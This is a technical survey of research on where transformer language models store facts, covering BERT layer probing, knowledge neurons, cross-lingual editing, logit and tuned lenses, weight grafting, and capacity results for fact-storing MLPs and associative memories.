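Versions of BERT that had received further training on another task did about as well as the original up to block 6, but lost most of their accuracy in the last blocks. The table shows T-REx accuracy and the error in predicting ordinary masked words (lower is better). MS MARCO is a large collection of search queries and web passages.

| Further training | Last block | Any block | Masked-word error |
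|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 34% | 2.12 |
| Ranking MS MARCO passages | 23% | 29% | 2.06 |
| Masked words in SQuAD | 15% | 23% | 1.76 |
| Masked words in MS MARCO | 14% | 21% | 1.93 |
| Finding answers in SQuAD 2 passages | 10% | 19% | 2.78 |
| Finding answers in SQuAD 1 passages | 6% | 15% | 2.93 |

The two versions trained to find answers in a passage also became worse at predicting ordinary words, so they probably lost some answers because they had become worse at filling blanks in general. The two trained further on masked words became better at predicting ordinary words but still lost about half of their T-REx answers. This is much better evidence of lost facts than the fall in BERT's accuracy after Namburi and colleagues pruned its vocabulary matrix, because that experiment had no comparable test on ordinary words.

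The lost facts weren't necessarily stored in the last blocks, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout the network and the accuracy after a block depends on every block below it. The ranking model kept most of its answers after extensive training on the same collection, so the loss depends on the task as well as the text. Wallat and colleagues suggest that judging whether a passage is relevant to a query requires knowing how things are related.

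### Neurons that raise the right answer

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for facts in much smaller units, individual neurons. A neuron here is one of the activations *m₁* to *mₙ* in a feed-forward network, and it multiplies one value vector. BERT-base has 3,072 neurons in each block and 36,864 in total.

They scored each neuron with integrated gradients, a method that turns an activation up gradually from zero and adds up its effect on the probability of the correct answer:

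score = m ∫₀¹ P′(αm) dα.

Here *m* is the neuron's normal activation, *P(x)* is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value *x*, and *P′* is the slope of *P*. As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron's activation goes from 0 to *m*. Suppose *m* is 2 and the slope at four points along the way is 0.09, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03 (invented numbers). The average slope is 0.06, so the score is 2 × 0.06 = 0.12, which means the neuron adds about 12 percentage points to the probability of the correct answer. Using only the slope at the normal activation would underestimate the effect, because the curve has flattened by then.

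Dai and colleagues used 20 points instead of four. If one neuron varies while the rest stay fixed, the integral is exactly *P(m) − P(0)*, the drop from switching that neuron off. Doing this separately for 36,864 neurons would take far longer than the 13.3 seconds per fact they report, so they probably varied many neurons at once, which would make each score one neuron's share of a joint effect.

Their test set contained 27,738 facts, each in about nine wordings. For each wording, they selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one, then kept only those that recurred in most wordings of the fact. This left an average of 4.1 neurons per fact. Two facts shared 1.2 neurons on average if they had the same relation, and almost none otherwise. Most of the selected neurons were in the topmost blocks.

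Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a 29% drop would lower a probability of 50% to 35.5%, which often leaves the same word as the most likely answer. Switching off the most active neurons instead lowered the probability by only 1.5%.

They also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's word embedding from the neurons' value vectors and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons instead. Because BERT uses the same vocabulary matrix for input embeddings and output predictions, this edit writes the new word's row of that matrix into the network. As with ROME, a successful edit doesn't show that the edited part held the old fact.

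A more informative test erased whole relations. The researchers zeroed the value vectors of the 20 neurons that occurred most often among the facts about birthplaces. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 1,450 to 2,996 on birthplace questions but only from 120.3 to 121.6 on the other relations. The damage was specific to the relation, but a neuron that helps with birthplaces in general does not hold the link between one person and one city.

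The concentration in the top blocks is harder to interpret, because Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the masked position, where BERT predicts the answer. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found the middle-block effect at the last token of the subject, and a search limited to the answer's position would have missed it. BERT might also retrieve a fact at the subject's tokens in a lower block and move it to the masked position later. Wallat and colleagues also read only the masked position, so their results have the same limitation.

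### The same method finds grammar

The method also finds neurons for grammar. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied it to sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be ungrammatical. In BERT it found one neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". The plural neuron appeared for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Both neurons were in the top three blocks, where the method had also located facts.

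Switching off the plural neuron made "two" and "several" less probable, although the search had not included those words. It also made "scattered" less probable, even though that word does not require a plural noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together. They argue that feed-forward networks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

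They also found that switching off the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. For facts, they cite an evaluation by other researchers in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Dai and colleagues' results partly answer this criticism. Grammar neurons and fact neurons can be different neurons in the same blocks, and the erasure test shows that some neurons matter far more for one relation than for others. In ordinary text, the neurons for Dublin as Ireland's capital were much more active in sentences that stated this fact than in some that only mentioned Dublin and Ireland. Removing one neuron out of 36,864 leaves many others that can support the right word, so a low rate of reversals is compatible with the neuron holding part of the information.

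The objection is stronger against the claim about location. In LLaMA-2 7B, a decoder-only model, most of the grammar neurons that Niu and colleagues list are in the last three of its 32 blocks. The method can therefore find neurons near the end of the network in decoder-only models as well as BERT-type ones. One likely reason is that few blocks are left to transform what a late neuron adds, which also makes late edits easier to aim. Finding a neuron near the output may only mean that its effect on the next word is easy to measure.

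### Edits in six languages

In *Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models*, Beniwal, D and Singh (2024) directly compared the two architectures by editing mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, and BLOOM-560M, a small decoder-only model with 24 blocks. They first trained each model to label claims such as "The capital of France is Paris" as true or false, then used MEND to reverse the label on one claim at a time. An edit counted as successful if the model also gave the new label to a reworded version of the claim, in the same language or another.

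The experiment used 1,193 claims and six languages, which form 36 combinations of editing and testing language. The table gives the average success rate over all 36 for models trained on English claims.

| Blocks edited | mBERT | BLOOM-560M |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| Middle four | 77.9% | 70.0% |
| Last four | 78.7% | 59.2% |
| Four scattered blocks | 69.3% | 60.7% |

Beniwal and colleagues conclude that encoder-only models store much of their factual knowledge in the last blocks and that BLOOM stores it in the middle blocks. Their conclusion about mBERT is based on a difference of 0.8 percentage points.

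That gap is too small to support the conclusion. With 1,193 claims, a single score near 78% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Averaging over 36 combinations reduces the error, but by an unknown amount, because every combination uses the same claims. The gap also averages over larger differences in both directions. The middle blocks did better for edits in English, French and Spanish, by eight points for Spanish, while the last blocks did better by three to six points for edits in Hindi, Gujarati and Bengali. A different set of languages could easily have reversed the order.

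Edits to the last blocks also changed more verdicts on unrelated claims. When the editing and testing languages were the same, mBERT kept its verdict on these claims 84.8% of the time after edits to the last blocks, compared with 92.5% after edits to the middle blocks. Because only two verdicts are possible, an edit that pushes the model towards "false" on everything will succeed on every claim where "false" was the intended verdict.

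The language of the initial training matters far more than 0.8 points. Averaging the other published scores in the same way gives:

| Model and training language | Middle four | Last four | Four scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, English | 77.9% | 78.7% | 69.3% |
| mBERT, French | 78.4% | 92.3% | 88.5% |
| mBERT, Spanish | 79.4% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| BLOOM, English | 70.0% | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| BLOOM, Hindi | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.1% |

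When mBERT was trained on French, its last blocks led by 14 points. But when the researchers edited those blocks in Hindi, the model's predictions for unrelated Hindi claims stayed the same only 55% of the time, little better than chance. When the model was trained on Spanish, scattered blocks beat both other groups.

BLOOM's ten-point lead for the middle blocks is too large to be sampling error, but it reverses when the initial training on true-or-false claims is in Hindi. Both versions of BLOOM started from the same pretrained weights, and so with the same facts in the same places. The success of an edit therefore seems to depend heavily on how the model learned to label claims true or false. Beniwal and colleagues instead interpret such shifts as a sign that training in another language moves the information to other layers. For that to happen, a fairly short round of training would have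 to relocate what BLOOM had learned in pretraining.

### Why masked-word training might place the answer late

There are still reasons to expect the architectures to differ. In a decoder-only model, the hidden state at "Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown" can't depend on the words that follow, so the model has to process the building's name without information about what the sentence will say about it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) reports that such models add information about the subject at its last token in early layers, and that information about the relation then reaches the end of the prompt.

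BERT could work in a different order. Its attention runs in both directions, so the subject's tokens can receive information about the question from the first block onwards. BERT could combine the subject with the relation first and then retrieve only the property the question asks for, in which case retrieval would happen later.

The training signal also differs, because a decoder-only model learns from every token but BERT from only about 15% of them. A masked position starts with no information about the missing word, so the network has to gather that information from the context and turn it into a word by the last block. Wallat and colleagues warn that the last blocks of BERT mostly contain knowledge of how to predict masked words, so high accuracy there may partly reflect skill at this task. They also suggest that BERT must first identify which mentions refer to the same person or thing.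 Earlier researchers found that this ability was centred on block 16 of 24 in BERT-large.

These explanations are plausible, but the difference between the two kinds of model may be smaller than it looks. They resemble each other at the position where the model gives its answer. BERT's accuracy there grows fastest after block 8 of 12, and the effect of attention at the end of the prompt in GPT-2 XL peaked around block 32 of 48, both two-thirds of the way up.

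The layer at which a fact seems to appear also depends on what a researcher tries to read out. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) tested numerical facts in large language models. Probes estimated the number well from the hidden states of intermediate layers, but the token for the number, such as "12", emerged only much later. The heads in *BERTnesia* predict a token. If BERT behaves similarly, its middle blocks may represent many facts that those heads can't yet decode.

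The evidence for the middle blocks of GPT-type models is also mixed. When Niu and colleagues applied causal tracing to grammatical patterns, they could no longer separate the early effect at the subject from the late effect at the end of the prompt. They report that many traces of individual facts also lack this separation.

To compare encoder-only and decoder-only models fairly, researchers would train one of each, at the same size and on the same text, and trace both at every position. If restoring the middle-block states at the subject's tokens brought back the answer in both, the apparent difference between the two types would come mostly from where researchers had looked.

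## How decoder-only models retrieve a fact before the vocabulary matrix is applied

When GPT-2 XL completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", attention has to bring information about Beats Music to the last position. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* describes three steps. Feed-forward networks in the lower blocks add information about the subject at its last token. Attention brings information about the relation, here ownership, to the last position. Attention in higher blocks then reads the subject's hidden state, extracts the property that fits the relation, and writes it to the last position.

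The researchers found this by studying GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts per model that the model completed correctly.

### Cutting the last position off from the subject

Attention weights come from a softmax over scores, so setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero. The researchers used this to stop the last position from attending to chosen words, in nine neighbouring blocks at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Cutting off attention to the subject in the middle and upper blocks lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Cutting off attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier blocks. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject, and the researchers saw the same order in prompts that mention the relation first.

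Without information about the subject, a model could rarely predict who owns Beats Music, so the answer's remaining probability must have depended on some other route. The subject's information may have reached the last position in blocks outside the window, as the researchers acknowledge, or passed through a word in between. The experiment is better evidence of when the information moves than of how much the answer depends on it.

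To find out what the subject's hidden state contained, they multiplied it by the vocabulary matrix and listed the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For "Iron Man", the list at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose with depth to nearly 50%. When they used the embedding of the subject's most informative token instead of the hidden state, the share averaged only 19%.

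Most of the increase came from the feed-forward networks. When the researchers zeroed the output of ten early feed-forward networks at the subject's last token, the share at layer 40 fell by about 88%. Zeroing the attention outputs there reduced it by less than 30%. Causal tracing had pointed to feed-forward networks in the middle blocks, and this result shows that those in lower blocks also contribute.

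For the third step, the researchers applied the vocabulary matrix to what each attention module added at the last position and counted an extraction event when the top token matched the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention module produced an extraction event for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for the feed-forward networks. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention rate to 30.2%. Replacing the subject's hidden states with versions from early blocks also reduced extraction, by up to half, so extraction by attention depends on the information that the feed-forward networks add.

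At the extraction events, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among some 50,000 tokens in the subject's hidden state, so the attention modules were not simply copying the top-ranked token.

In about two-thirds of prompts, a single module favoured the answer, such as "Paris", by itself before the later blocks had added anything. No module would have to do this if the vocabulary matrix combined "the tower" and "name of a city" into "Paris". An attention module can read several words at once, so its output might still mix the two kinds of information, but even then the combining would have begun before the end of the network.

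### Subject and answer in the weights of one attention head

An attention module consists of several heads, each with its own attention pattern and its own matrices. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads in each block. When a head reads a vector, it multiplies it by a fixed matrix *M* and adds the result at the current position. We can therefore calculate which answers a head would favour for a subject without running the model at all:

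score of answer *t* for subject token *s* = w_t · (M e_s),

where *e_s* is the embedding of the subject token and *w_t* is the answer's row in the vocabulary matrix.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* counts a subject-answer pair as encoded in an attention head if the answer is among the head's ten highest-scoring tokens for any of the subject's tokens. At least one head encoded the pair in 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the pairs were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some heads encoded hundreds of pairs each.

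If the ten tokens were random and the subject had three tokens, the 25 heads in one block would include the answer only about 1.5% of the time, far less often than observed. That baseline would be higher if some heads favour related words in general, such as cities for anything geographical. The researchers don't report how often the heads list a wrong answer of the right type.

The calculation uses the same vocabulary matrix and input embeddings for every head, so if one head links a subject to its answer and another doesn't, the difference must be in *M*. The heads are therefore good candidates for fact-specific parts of the model. But for most extraction events no head passed the test, perhaps because the calculation uses bare embeddings, while real heads receive hidden states that earlier blocks have already enriched.

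Other heads seem to handle a whole type of fact. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models prompts that state a false capital for a country and then ask for its capital. If the prompt claims that Poland's capital is London, the model can repeat "London" or recall "Warsaw". For each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B, they multiplied the head's output by the vocabulary rows for the two cities and subtracted one score from the other. A head in layer 15 of 24 consistently favoured the memorised capital.

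Multiplying that head's contribution by −0.7 made the model give the false capital in 88% of cases and the memorised one in 4%. The experiment covered 62,992 combinations of countries and false capitals and left the vocabulary matrix unchanged. The negative factor makes the head lower the score of "Warsaw", so it has a larger effect than switching the head off would have. The head works for many countries and promotes geographical words generally. Like the birthplace neurons in BERT, it helps with a relation rather than storing one country's capital.

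### The logit lens

Many of these experiments apply the vocabulary matrix to vectors from inside the network. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced this technique, the logit lens, in 2020. It takes the hidden state after block ℓ and treats it as if it were the last one:

z_ℓ = W · norm(h_ℓ),

where norm is the usual rescaling before the vocabulary matrix *W*. Because the hidden state is a running total, this gives the prediction the model would make if all the later blocks added nothing.

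The logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but badly for several other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32. For BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token.

The lens is also biased towards some tokens. Averaged over a large amount of text, its predictions for GPT-Neo differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one with 160 million weights and one with 12 billion, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

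Belrose and colleagues give two main reasons why the logit lens can misread intermediate layers. Later blocks may add vectors whose average is far from zero, and the lens leaves out that average. Different blocks can also represent the same information in different directions, while the vocabulary matrix is trained to decode the directions used after the final block.

They also note that a few entries of the hidden state often vary far more than the rest, and that removing one can drastically harm a model. This makes it more plausible that pruning small weights ruined Vicuna-7B in the 2023 experiment.

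Their alternative, the tuned lens, first converts the hidden state into the form that the vocabulary matrix expects:

z_ℓ = W · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

For each block, Belrose and colleagues train a matrix *A* and a vector *b* so that the result matches the model's final predictions as closely as possible. They keep the vocabulary matrix *W* fixed, whereas Wallat and colleagues trained a new one for every block in their experiment on BERT. Belrose and colleagues report that training a new vocabulary matrix takes more steps and a larger batch, and that the resulting predictions are often worse.

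*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses in a model with 12 blocks, using 204,800 tokens of text. The table shows how often the top token was correct.

| Hidden state after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| block 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| block 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| block 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| block 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| block 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| block 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| block 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

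With the tuned lens, the right token ranked first after at least one block for 47% of the text. For only 3%, it first reached that rank after the last block. One of those late cases involved a fact, the word "second" in a sentence about the speed of light.

### How deep in the network the answer surfaces

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens on factual prompts that the models completed correctly. Single-token answers first appeared on average around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B. Both models have 32 blocks, so between a third and half of the network remained.

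When an answer had several tokens, its first token surfaced later than in shorter answers, around layer 25 in both models. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first token surfaced at about layer 27 on average, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. We would expect this if most of the recall happens at the first token. For example, predicting "City" after "New York" hardly requires recalling where the Statue of Liberty is.

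These are the depths at which an answer first appears, and its rank can fall again in later layers. Gupta and colleagues also recorded when the token's rank settled for good and found a similar pattern. These results cover only correct answers, because their length is easy to determine. Among wrong factual answers, unlike correct ones, multi-token answers did not take more depth than single-token answers.

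The tuned lens might show an answer too early. Its training rewards whatever helps predict the final output, and *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) warns that this biases the lens towards the eventual output and away from intermediate values. If a middle hidden state contained "Poland" and "capital" but not yet "Warsaw", the added matrix *A* could learn to supply part of the missing link. Belrose and colleagues trained each matrix on about 65 million tokens, far more than the two million that Wallat and colleagues used for BERT.

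A different test suggests that the lens tracks a real change inside the model. Gupta and colleagues took the hidden state at the answer position of a sentiment question and inserted it at the same depth while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still chose among A, B, C and D when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a late one. The switch happened at about the depth the lens predicted in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but not in Llama3-8B. This test concerns the type of answer, so it doesn't confirm the exact depths the lens gives for facts.

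The choice of lens matters less near the output. *Reading Between the Dots* compared the logit lens with a newer method, the J-lens, on problems in which DeepSeek V3 had to add two numerical facts. One layer before the output, the correct sum ranked first among the integers in 88.5% of examples with the logit lens and 88.1% with the J-lens.

If a fact can be decoded from a middle layer, the last blocks can't be the only place that stores it. But the vocabulary matrix might still supply the link between subject and answer, because both lenses use it at every depth. To rule this out, we need a vocabulary matrix that was never trained on the fact.

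### Grafting fine-tuned weights onto the original model

Fine-tuning provides such a matrix, because researchers can keep a copy of the model from before it learned a fact. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) used about 10,000 short texts and questions to teach four models about 1,000 invented films, each starring two real actors. The models then had to name the co-star from the training set when given a prompt such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with".

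They then ran the original model one token at a time, temporarily replacing some of its weights with fine-tuned ones, and could choose different weights for each token. For example, the model could process "Brad Pitt" with fine-tuned weights and the rest of the prompt with the original ones. Attention at later words could still use what the fine-tuned weights had computed at the name. Unlike zeroing or restoring a hidden state, replacing weights preserves what earlier blocks computed.

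Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two places gave almost none. Nief and colleagues conclude that the models had two routes to the new facts:

- On the enrichment route, the model adds the information while it processes the actor's name, and ordinary attention can fetch it later. This is close to the mechanism described for pretrained facts.
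- On the recall route, the original weights process the name, so the name's hidden state contains nothing about the new film. The fine-tuned weights retrieve the co-star at the last token.

Either route was enough for some facts. The recall route alone got Gemma roughly halfway, but it was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia than in Gemma and Llama 3.2.

To find which parts of the model recall a fact, the researchers used the reversal curse, in which a model trained only on "A starred with B" usually can't complete "B starred with". They trained one model on each pair of actors in a single order and another on both orders. Both models learned the form of the sentence, but only the second learned the answer in the order being tested. The researchers then moved parts of the second model into the first, at the last token only.

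The feed-forward network and the attention module's output matrix together worked almost as well as the feed-forward network and the full attention module. The output matrix turns the combined results of the heads into the vector that attention adds. In Gemma and Llama, these two parts from the last quarter of the blocks recovered most of the accuracy. Leaving out the output matrix lowered accuracy by more than a quarter.

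This is the best evidence so far that the last blocks of some decoder-only models can hold facts, but it concerns facts learned in fine-tuning, which a model might store in different places from those learned in pretraining. It does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that removing attention harms recall more than removing feed-forward networks, because the two experiments test different things. Zeroing attention blocks information about the subject, while grafting keeps the original attention, which still delivers that information, so only the new knowledge is missing.

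In their main runs, Nief and colleagues computed the final scores with the original model's vocabulary matrix, which predates the fine-tuning and can't contain anything about the invented films. The models still produced the new co-stars. The fine-tuned matrix gave the same pattern, with higher accuracy when the fine-tuned weights were applied only to the first actor's name. For these facts, then, the link between the two actors was mostly in the blocks or the input embeddings, and the original matrix could turn the result into a name.

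Nief and colleagues used a generous accuracy measure, counting an answer as correct if the target was among the five most probable tokens. In one Gemma example, the target, "Uta", ranked fifth with a probability of 0.8%, while "John" had 90%. With stricter measures the pattern was the same, but each route was weaker by itself.

The training was also artificial and fairly aggressive. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about twenty real films released after the model, grafting at both places again recovered nearly everything, but the separate routes were weaker. Gentler fine-tuning had a similar effect. The four models had between one and three billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

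### Feed-forward networks built to store facts

Removing or replacing a feed-forward network can show that it contributes to recall, but not how many facts it could hold alone. Two groups of researchers with several members in common have studied this capacity by calculating weights that provably store a given set of facts. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues published *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* in 2025, and Garcia, Liu and colleagues published *MLPs are Hebbians* in 2026.

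They describe a fact as a pair of a key and a value. In a set of capitals, "France" would be a key and "Paris" its value. The key vector *k* is what the feed-forward network receives, and the value vector *v* is the output embedding of the answer, which corresponds to a row of the vocabulary matrix. A network *g* stores the set if the right value always gets the highest score:

g(k_i) · v_right > g(k_i) · v_wrong, for every key and every wrong value.

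This is the same scoring rule a language model uses at its output, except that the network's output replaces the last hidden state.

Such a network has a minimum size. *F* keys with *V* possible values each allow V^F sets of facts, so specifying one set takes F log₂ V bits, or about 10,000 bits for 1,000 facts with 1,000 possible answers each. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to F log V.

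The simplest way to build a memory is to multiply each value vector by its key vector and add up the results:

M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_F k_Fᵀ.

Each *v* is the value for the key with the same number. Suppose the memory holds two facts, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the Colosseum is in Rome. All the key and value vectors have length 1. The two keys have a dot product of 0.6, and the vectors for Paris and Rome are at right angles. Multiplying *M* by the tower's key gives 1 × Paris + 0.6 × Rome, so Paris has the higher score. If we add the Trevi Fountain, which is also in Rome and whose key also has a dot product of 0.6 with the tower's, the score for Rome rises to 1.2 and the memory returns Rome for the tower. The facts interfere because their keys are too similar.

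Garcia and colleagues reduce this interference by first turning each key into a list of *m* products:

φ(k) = (Ak) ⊙ (Gk),

where *A* and *G* are random matrices and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. They then store φ(*k*) instead of *k*. The result has the form of a gated feed-forward network, similar to those in LLaMA, but with a simpler activation function. If the key and value vectors point evenly in all directions, the right answer leads every wrong one by at least

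1 − C √(F log F / (md)),

where *d* is the length of the vectors and *C* is a constant. The lead stays positive if *md* grows in proportion to F log F. Since the number of weights is proportional to *md*, the construction matches the theoretical limit apart from a constant factor. The constant still matters in practice. The most efficient version needed about 6 to 10 times as many weights as a network trained by gradient descent on the same facts.

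When Garcia and colleagues put trained fact-storing networks into a transformer block, the block could use them reliably only when the lead was well above zero, because attention delivers a slightly inaccurate key.

The output embeddings affect how many weights the network needs. Suppose two answers have the vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0). If the network outputs (1, 0) to choose the first answer, the scores are 1 and 2, and the second answer wins. It has to output a vector such as (−1, 0), which gives scores of −1 and −2. When many answers have similar vectors, the network has less room for error. Dugan and colleagues measure this with decodability, ρ, which is large when the right answer is easy to separate from all the others. In their construction, the number of weights grows as F log V / ρ². Decodability predicted the required network size with an R² above 0.97, both for their constructions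 and for networks trained by gradient descent.

But in these constructions, the output embeddings contain none of the facts. The same embeddings have to work for every possible set of facts, including one in which Paris is the capital of the United States, and only the weights of the feed-forward network change between sets. The embeddings determine which vectors represent which answers, and the network has to produce the right vector for each question.

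Both groups used this separation to edit facts. They trained a single-block transformer on sentences about books and their authors, with a frozen fact-storing network inside it. To change some of the facts, they replaced that network with a new one that stored the revised set, without training anything else.

Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of the facts this way and calculated a single score covering edited facts, unedited facts and reworded prompts. The swap scored 0.999 out of 1, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit, the best of the existing editing methods they tried. Perplexity on words unrelated to the facts increased by only 2%. A network with calculated weights scored above 0.98. In the earlier paper, Dugan and colleagues replaced every fact, and the model gave the new answers more than 99% of the time.

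This is a much more demanding test than changing one answer with ROME or MEND. Taking out the old feed-forward network removed the old facts, and putting in the new one restored the facts that had not been edited. The vocabulary matrix did not change. In this small model, the feed-forward network was needed, editable and fact-specific, so it held the facts in all three senses.

However, Dugan and colleagues deliberately stored the facts in the feed-forward network. They trained the rest of the model around it, so there was little need for the other parts to store the facts too. In a related test with meaningless filler words, they also removed the residual connections, which carry a hidden state past the feed-forward network unchanged, and fixed some of the attention matrices. An ordinary transformer has these connections, which allow its embeddings and vocabulary matrix to learn associations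 of their own.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that almost any feed-forward network can be rewritten exactly as a memory of keys and values. The proof works for any sufficiently varied set of examples we choose to treat as stored, so it doesn't show that a pretrained network contains facts about them. Garcia and colleagues leave pretrained models for future work, along with questions that require several facts in a row, such as the birthplace of a book's author.

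## Changing only the vocabulary matrix

Pruning the vocabulary matrix tests whether a model needs it, but not what the matrix could hold. Since the matrix receives only the last hidden state, any difference between two subjects has to come from the rest of the network. But the matrix could still turn that difference into different answers.

### A model with no blocks, and one with a single attention module

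Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no blocks, whose predictions all fit in one table, *T = WE*, where the columns of *E* are the input embeddings. The table has one column for each current token and one row for each possible next token. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" end in the same token, so the model uses the same column and makes the same prediction for both.

The model can only approximate even this table, because at LLaMA-7B's size the table would have about a billion entries, while the two matrices together would have only 262 million weights.

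One attention module is enough to separate the two prompts. Elhage and colleagues show that such a model can learn patterns like "Colosseum … in Rome", where an earlier token and the current one jointly predict the next. If the attention head has the matrix *M* and gives "Colosseum" the weight *a*, and we ignore normalisation, then

score of "Rome" = w_Rome · e_in + a w_Rome · (M e_Colosseum).

If *M* turns the embedding of "Colosseum" into a vector that points along the row for "Rome", the head stores the link between the two. If *M* only copies the embedding into a part of the hidden state that the direct path doesn't use, the vocabulary matrix has to store the link.

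### Fitting any answers exactly

Suppose the blocks of a large model also did no more than identify the subject. We can calculate how many links *W* could hold by itself. Take *n* prompts, write their last hidden states as the columns of a matrix *H*, and put the scores we want in a matrix *Z*. If the hidden states are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then the matrix

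W′ = W + (Z − WH)(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ

produces exactly those scores, because W′H = WH + Z − WH = Z.

At most *d* vectors of length *d* can be linearly independent. In LLaMA-7B, *d* is 4,096, so changing only the vocabulary matrix could produce any answers we like, even random ones, for up to 4,096 prompts whose final hidden vectors are linearly independent.

The new matrix can also change the scores for other prompts, unless their hidden states are at right angles to all *n* columns. When *n* reaches 4,096, no hidden state is at right angles to all of them, and the chosen scores fix every weight in the matrix. The matrix then can't be adjusted to fit the rest of the model's text.

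A model doesn't need an exact fit, because it answers correctly whenever the right token has the highest score. The table shows an invented example in which each hidden state has two numbers. The exact fit uses the rows (5, −3.75) for "Paris" and (0, 6.25) for "Rome", which give the first two prompts the scores we chose. The other matrix uses (1, −1) for "Paris" and (0, 0) for "Rome".

| Subject of the prompt | Hidden state | Exact fit: Paris, Rome | Other matrix: Paris, Rome |
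|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | 5, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Colosseum | (0.6, 0.8) | 0, 5 | −0.2, 0 |
| Arc de Triomphe | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.75, 3.75 | 0.2, 0 |

The model places the Arc de Triomphe in Rome when it uses the exact-fit matrix. With the other matrix, it places all three buildings correctly, two of them by a narrow margin.

### Getting only the top token right

Research on associative memories has established the extent of this advantage. In these studies, the memory is a *d* × *d* matrix *M* that links fixed input vectors to fixed output vectors, and it succeeds if the right output scores highest for every input. The results also apply to the vocabulary matrix *W*, because we can replace *W* with the product *WM*, which has the same shape. *W* can therefore store at least as much as *M* could.

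Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that when the vectors are random and every input has a different answer, the number of associations the memory can store grows almost in proportion to *d*², the number of weights in *M*. If the memory had to reproduce each output vector exactly, it could store only about *d*.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated the precise limit for large *d*. The largest number of associations *p* satisfies

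p log p = d² / 2.

The formula was derived from a simplified problem in which each input has its own set of competing outputs. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proved it for the original problem. With *d* = 4,096, the formula allows about 630,000 associations. LLaMA-7B has 32,000 tokens, so it would run out of different answers long before reaching that limit. The formula also implies that a hidden state of about 815 numbers would be enough to give every token its own subject.

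The simplest memory adds up the products of output and input vectors, as in the earlier example with the Colosseum and the Trevi Fountain. It can store associations only up to p log p = d² / 8, because its right scores vary as widely as its wrong ones, and some right scores fall below the highest wrong score. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the best matrix raises each right score just above the level that the highest wrong score typically reaches, which is about √(2 log p) standard deviations, or 4.6 for 32,000 tokens. In a memory close to its limit, right scores would therefore be only slightly higher than the highest wrong ones, and small pruning errors would probably change many of its answers.

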